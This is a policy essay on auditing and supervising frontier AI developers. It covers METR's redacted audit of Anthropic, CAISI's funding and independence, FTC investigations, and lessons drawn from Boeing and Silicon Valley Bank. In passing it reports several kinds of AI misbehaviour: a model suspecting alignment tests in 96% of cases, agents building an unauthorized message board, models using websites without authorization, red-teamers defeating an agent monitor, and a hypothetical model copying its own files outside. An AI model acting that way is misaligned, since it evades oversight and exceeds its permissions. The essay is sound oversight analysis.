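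From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is below two, so the public statement was accurate by that measure. But a reader could easily have taken the statement to mean 1.3, and could not have known that Anthropic thought the acceleration might already have passed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor who checked only whether each published sentence was true would have found no problem.

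In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thinks those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An Associated Press story published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

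Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on expectations for future models, not observations of current ones. METR and Anthropic therefore still interpret the evidence from the summer differently.

### What a reader can do with a redacted audit

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

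Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. This concern is reasonable, because a safety audit shouldn't help every laboratory accelerate. But Anthropic decided for itself what was too dangerous to publish, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

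Redaction does little damage when the evidence is simple. If an auditor reports that she saw Alder's contract with an outside tester, dated March 3, readers lose little by not seeing it, because the only question is whether it existed. Much of METR's evidence, however, had several plausible interpretations, and the METR staff who worked on the study disagreed among themselves. Another expert with the same files might have reached a different conclusion, and a reader of the public version can't tell how likely that is. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than it should for such an important question.

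Readers could rely more on the evidence in some of METR's earlier work. In its review of the sabotage report, METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Readers can tell these cases from the November report only because METR kept the right to disclose the redactions' effects. Without that right, the November report might simply have looked short of evidence.

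Officials could read the full version without revealing useful details to competitors. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators receive unredacted audit reports, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted version of this one. A government could also ask a second auditor to study the same files and publish only whether it agreed with the first. Either approach would be a better check than leaving the public to decide whether METR is trustworthy.

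Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak. METR (2026) describes sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and using codenames for unreleased models. Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they did not reach anything sensitive.

### Models that suspect a test

Full access to a model is less useful if the model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports on a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

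A model that considers whether it is being tested may dismiss the idea or behave the same way regardless, but a tester can't assume so. If she runs a model 1,000 times, sees no misbehavior and trusts every run, she can rule out a failure rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence. If she can trust only the 4% of runs in which the model didn't mention a test, she has 40 runs and can rule out only a rate above about 7%. Even those 40 may mislead her, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

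Tests can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model might behave well because it thinks it is being watched, or attack a computer because it thinks the computer is simulated. UK AISI had the second problem with OpenAI's Astra. More realistic tests help, but UK AISI found that they can also put real people at risk.

Another approach is to study what a model does in ordinary work. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI report based partly on 25 expert interviews, distinguishes audits before release from monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. If audits become less reliable, supervisors will have to depend more on monitoring and investigations. A developer's logs of internal use record months of real tasks, which give a model fewer signs that it is being tested than audits do.

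Developers' monitoring systems need checking too. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as METR had at Anthropic in March.

### Recognizing an empty audit

Suppose Alder publishes a letter from its auditor that reads, in full: "We reviewed Alder's safeguards and found them consistent with its framework." The letter doesn't identify the model, the evidence or the dates, so it could be true of almost any company with a vague framework.

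A useful letter would state that the auditor sent 1,000 of her own requests to a named version of the model in May, and that the model answered six. It would also state that Alder refused to show her its records of internal use, and that the finding no longer applies if Alder changes its filter. Such a letter would be less effective as advertising, but it could help a hospital choose a model.

The easiest way to recognize an empty audit is to ask what result would have counted against the company. There may be none if the company chose the tests after seeing how its model performed on them. It is also a bad sign if the auditor tested one model but certified the whole company, or gave a confident conclusion without mentioning any access the company refused. One clean report is little evidence either way, since some companies will deserve one, but an auditor who has examined ten developers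 and never found anything wrong deserves more suspicion.

A regulator could test the auditor by arranging for Alder's senior managers to disconnect a filter from one harmless test system without telling her. If she missed it, readers should put less trust in her other clean reports.

Whether an accident at an audited company shows that the audit failed depends on what the auditor certified. If an auditor had reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's biological filters ran on all of its traffic, the discovery of the unfiltered contractor chats would have shown that her audit had failed. If she had certified only the public product, her finding could still have been correct, and anyone who had taken it as an assurance about the whole company would have misread it.

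## What regulators and firms need for checking to work

A sound audit helps little if nobody in government can judge it. An official has to be able to study the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report, or to see that the letter praising Alder, the imaginary large laboratory, could describe almost any company. Alder also has to be willing to show officials its bad results, which depends on how it expects them to respond.

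### Legal standing and money

CAISI tests models for the federal government but has no statutory basis. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted in May that it lacked permanent legal standing, and Congress has not given it any since. An administration can shrink or close the center without asking Congress, just as it can rename it, so a developer planning two years ahead can't be sure who will test its models.

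The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. If nothing replaces the loan, CAISI will lose a third of its budget. IFP thinks even a limited center that runs basic evaluations and writes baseline standards needs $26 million a year.

The administration has asked for about that much. NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses CAISI, planned in a budget presentation to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the center probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

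The New York Fed's teams for the largest banks averaged 12 people each. If CAISI assigned a team of that size to each of six frontier developers, at $250,000 per person a year, the 72 staff would cost $18 million a year before CAISI paid for any computing. That is more than CAISI's whole budget for 2026.

Other governments spend more. CAISI's yearly $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). UK AISI's recruitment material has listed funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission has said the AI Office has more than 125 staff, though many work on innovation policy and other parts of the AI Act rather than frontier models.

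New York charges large developers for the cost of the office that administers the RAISE Act. If the office cost $6 million a year and six developers split the bill equally, Alder would pay $1 million, which it earns in about 45 minutes. Fees protect an agency from a legislature that loses interest, but they can also make it dependent on the companies. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US bank regulator, got 12–15% of its revenue from a single bank, Washington Mutual, in the years before the bank's 2008 collapse. Banks could switch regulators by changing their charters, which gave the office a reason to keep its largest customer happy. New York's developers can't choose another office, so the danger is smaller there.

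An agency that is short of money may also use resources provided by the companies it tests. Anthropic promised government testers a large allocation of computing power when Fable 5 returned to the market. The offer was useful, but testers who depend on it could lose it after an unwelcome finding.

### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became CAISI's director. Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the job, but the administration forced him out after four days. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to Quartz (2026), the Commerce Department gave no reason. NIST's director has also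 run CAISI since then.

Someone who owns shares in Anthropic shouldn't judge its models or its competitors' models. But Burns had given up the equity, and an agency that rejected everyone who had worked at a frontier laboratory would exclude many of the people who best understand how to test frontier models. A more sensible rule would make new officials sell their shares and keep them out of decisions about a former employer for a year or two. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and nobody seems to have objected, which makes the removal look more like politics than concern about conflicts of interest.

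Wills suggests that governments unable to match the laboratories' salaries can attract talented people by offering real authority and a chance to serve the public. Such an offer is harder to make after two directors have left in three months. Outsiders can suspect that an agency lacks expertise when its reports mostly repeat the developer's figures, or when its staff never propose a test the developer hasn't already run.

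### Powers to demand information

*From Principles to Rules* recommends giving regulators both regular reports and investigative powers. CAISI cannot compel developers to report or to submit to investigation, and the three states can require reports but cannot routinely inspect a developer's logs. The European Union learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post, which suggests that the reporting system isn't working.

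Officials who can demand sensitive material need somewhere safe to keep it. CAISI can test models in classified environments, but a model's weights are safest if they never move. Officials could run their most intrusive tests on the developer's premises, using machines the developer has disconnected from its other systems. Without such an arrangement, a supervisor will end up testing through the public interface.

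### Independence from politicians and companies

In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had since been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then, CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations, and Congress had been asking why since August.

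The administration has a reasonable case for better coordination. In June, Commerce restricted Fable 5 even though, according to Anthropic, CAISI thought highly of the model's safeguards. Officials closer to the president might also win CAISI more money and attention. But critics quoted by ABC News worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. The president's advisers should be able to decide how to respond to a dangerous model, but not to change the test result first. Publishing the result is the simplest way to prevent that.

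Job protection has limited effect. Federal law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct in an agency. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen without that notice. A similar rule for CAISI's director would at least make it embarrassing to remove one after four days.

Companies can influence an agency without bribing or threatening anyone. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry might capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, nine mentioned controlling information, and seven mentioned status, which leads officials to defer to people they admire. These opinions don't measure how much influence industry has, but they fit the problem Wills describes, in which supervisors become too deferential to an industry that knows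 more and pays better.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has limited its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant so that they don't become too close to the staff. An AI agency could rotate people more often, since it would have few companies to cover and the technology changes quickly, but it would lose some knowledge of a company with each rotation. A waiting period before testers can join a company they have examined would also help, although a long one would make testers harder to recruit.

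### What a developer needs

Suppose Alder's engineers find that an unreleased model has copied some of its own files to an outside server. They don't know whether this was a bug, and no law requires them to report it yet. Alder is more likely to call the government if it knows whom to call.

In October 2026 it was hard to say which office Alder should call. CAISI tested models, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decided which ones the executive order covered, and Kratsios and Cairncross had a role in managing CAISI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was coordinating federal AI policy. Each might have had a good reason to be told, but Alder needs one office that takes the call and passes the information to whoever else should have it. A company negotiating with several senior officials at once can get conflicting instructions and be tempted to look for the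 most lenient official.

Alder also needs published criteria, so that its engineers know whether two copied files matter as much as 2,000. The framework for Executive Order 14409 is secret, so it gives most companies no such guidance. Officials should also have a deadline for responding. Alder can delay its launch by ten days if it knows it will have an answer by then, but if the wait could be any length, its managers may decide that a doubtful result isn't worth mentioning.

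Trade secrets are easier to protect, because a federal employee who improperly discloses a company's secrets already commits a crime. A leak is more likely to come from a tester who remembers how Alder trains its models and then takes a job with a competitor. This is another argument for a waiting period.

The last two conditions are equal treatment of competitors and limits on how the government uses what a company tells it. A federal investigation has put both in doubt.

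### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation had begun that summer. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR. Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands ask for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

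Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, notes that the companies had themselves disclosed incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. The FTC has not said whether it has found any violation. Inc. Russia, summarizing The Wall Street Journal, reports that an FTC official attributed the need for an investigation to AI executives' public and private statements about their technology possibly destroying humanity. This gives executives a reason to say less and to let lawyers edit the next risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, argues that system cards and incident logs are starting to look like evidence.

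METR is also in an awkward position, because a developer may let an evaluator see less if the FTC can collect the evaluator's notes. In August, METR had reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were communicating through an unauthorized message board they had built inside the company's systems.

The administration has also sent companies mixed signals. In October, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force told the whole industry to notify it of incidents immediately. One of the Force's two chairs is Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, so a company that obeys may be reporting to the head of the agency investigating it.

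There is no good evidence yet that developers have become less open. In October, after the investigation was public, Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government websites without authorization. Secrecy was also a problem before the FTC got involved. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told investigators of far more loss-of-control incidents than it had reported publicly. If that is right, OpenAI gave information in response to a legal demand that it had not shared voluntarily.

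Another reason not to shield developers is that other people get hurt. Brinsa describes how, starting in April, three Claude models got into the real systems of three organizations because someone had misconfigured a test. Anthropic found out in late July, and the two affected organizations it reached had noticed nothing. The affected organizations had a right to know and perhaps to compensation, and it would be strange if Anthropic could avoid paying by telling an official first. Ferguson has similarly suggested that developers who instruct agents in security tests that end in hacks should be liable for the harm, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

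Aviation offers a workable compromise. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The FAA can still record the violation if it finds out another way.

An AI law could work similarly. If Alder reported the copied files within 72 hours, the supervisor could not fine it for that incident alone or give the report to the FTC. The FTC could still demand the server logs from Alder, and anyone the model harmed could still sue. Congress similarly lets banks show their supervisors documents covered by attorney-client privilege without losing the privilege against everyone else.

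The evidence is mixed on whether regulators treat AI developers equally. In its stock market filing, Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. According to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, the FTC's demand for testimony, sent the day Anthropic pitched its shares to investors, appears to confirm the warning. But an FTC spokesperson said, without giving names, that people at other AI companies had also received such demands. The FTC could settle the question by publishing how many demands it has sent to each company.

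### Separating the test from the verdict

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the standards and decides which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch mistakes.

Suppose a model counts as covered if it scores above 60 on a secret hacking test, and Alder's scores 62 because the scoring software counts one success twice. The people who wrote the software are unlikely to notice the mistake. They could also help a company the White House likes by moving the threshold to 65 after seeing its score, and nobody else would know.

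The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the department. They don't depend on developers for funding, so they have no financial stake in whether a model is covered. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

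This is a good way to gain independence from the companies and needs no new institution, but it does less to gain independence from the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would choose and pay the people who check one of its own agencies. The assessors should at least be able to send their disagreements to the congressional intelligence committees, which can read classified reports. The proposal would also take extra time and money, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centers already exist.

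### Delegation, and what happened at Boeing

Dean Ball, who would base coverage on a company's spending, has also proposed that private organizations do much of the checking. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the government would license these organizations to set standards and certify developers that choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits. If an organization did its job negligently, the government could revoke its license, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection.

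Private bodies can pay market salaries and change their standards quickly, and the government only has to supervise a few of them. But developers choose who certifies them, and would prefer a lenient certifier. Revoking a certifier's license is also a drastic remedy. If one body had certified four of the six largest developers, revoking its license would expose all four to lawsuits at once, so officials might tolerate a good deal of negligence before doing so.

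Aircraft certification shows how delegation can fail. The FAA has long let employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acting on faulty data from a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. During development, Boeing had increased how far the software could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that Boeing had not updated the certification documents with the changes, and that the FAA knew too little about the software to assess Boeing's plans independently.

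The Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf were in a difficult position too. In a 2016 internal survey that congressional investigators found, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months later.

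The people doing the checking weren't independent of the company, and the FAA no longer understood the plane well enough to notice what they had missed. Its failure to ground the planes was a separate mistake, because by then it had its own alarming estimate of the risk. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this checking, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

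Congress didn't end delegation, partly because ending it would have been very expensive. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. For frontier AI, teams for six developers would need only 72 people, so the government could afford to do much of the checking itself and to repeat a sample of whatever it delegated.

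### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its government supervisors had most of the powers an AI supervisor might want. Its assets had tripled in two years, to $211 billion, and it had invested heavily in bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9 depositors withdrew about $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve's review, published that April by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and had not made it fix the ones they found. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors still hadn't finished a formal understanding with the bank about its risk management, which they had been preparing since the previous summer.

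Staff told the review that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of Fed supervisors fell by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. The bank grew past the Fed's $100 billion threshold in 2021, which moved it to a different supervisory team with stricter standards. The new team had to get to know the bank just as its problems were getting worse. Officials could face the same difficulty when a fast-growing AI laboratory passes a threshold.

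The Fed had legal authority, money and access to information, but according to Barr, it had too few staff and lacked the institutional backing to act before the evidence was complete. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, doubted that the central bank could review itself and asked for an independent investigation. She has also argued that supervisors focused too much on process and too little on the bank's basic financial risks.

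Both explanations are plausible, but they imply different remedies. Barr's implies that an AI supervisor should act sooner, on incomplete evidence. Bowman's is harder to apply to AI, which has no agreed measure of risk, so an AI supervisor will have to examine processes. The supervisor can still give priority to findings that could lead to serious harm and set a date by which someone senior must act on each one. Banks took an average of 1.4 years to resolve the New York Fed's mildest findings, and an AI developer might replace its leading model several times in that period.

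### A checklist for legislators

Each question below has a warning sign that should appear before a disaster. A bill's most serious failures are those on powers or deadlines, because good staff and a generous budget can't make up for them.

| Question to ask about the bill | Warning sign once it is law |
|---|---|
| Does a statute create the agency and say who runs it? | The administration moves or renames it without a vote |
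| Is its funding secure for several years, from a source that developers can't withdraw? | It relies on companies for computing power |
| Can it hire from the laboratories under published rules on conflicts of interest? | Its reports repeat the developers' own figures |
| Can it demand logs and interviews without suing? | Officials learn of incidents from company blogs |
| Can it handle weights and secrets safely? | It can test only through the public interface |
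| Must it publish its findings, with reasons for any redaction? | It stops publishing and doesn't explain why |
| Does someone else check the people who set the test? | The threshold changes after a model has taken the test |
| If private bodies do the checking, does the government repeat some of their work? | No developer ever fails |
| Does every serious finding have a deadline and an automatic next step? | Old findings pile up at a fast-growing company |
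| Do developers have published criteria, one office to call and a date for its answer? | Companies negotiate with several officials at once |
| Does the law limit who else may use a developer's reports, without blocking claims by people it harmed? | Reports contain only the legal minimum |
| Must officials explain why they treat similar companies differently? | Companies in dispute with the government get most of the demands |
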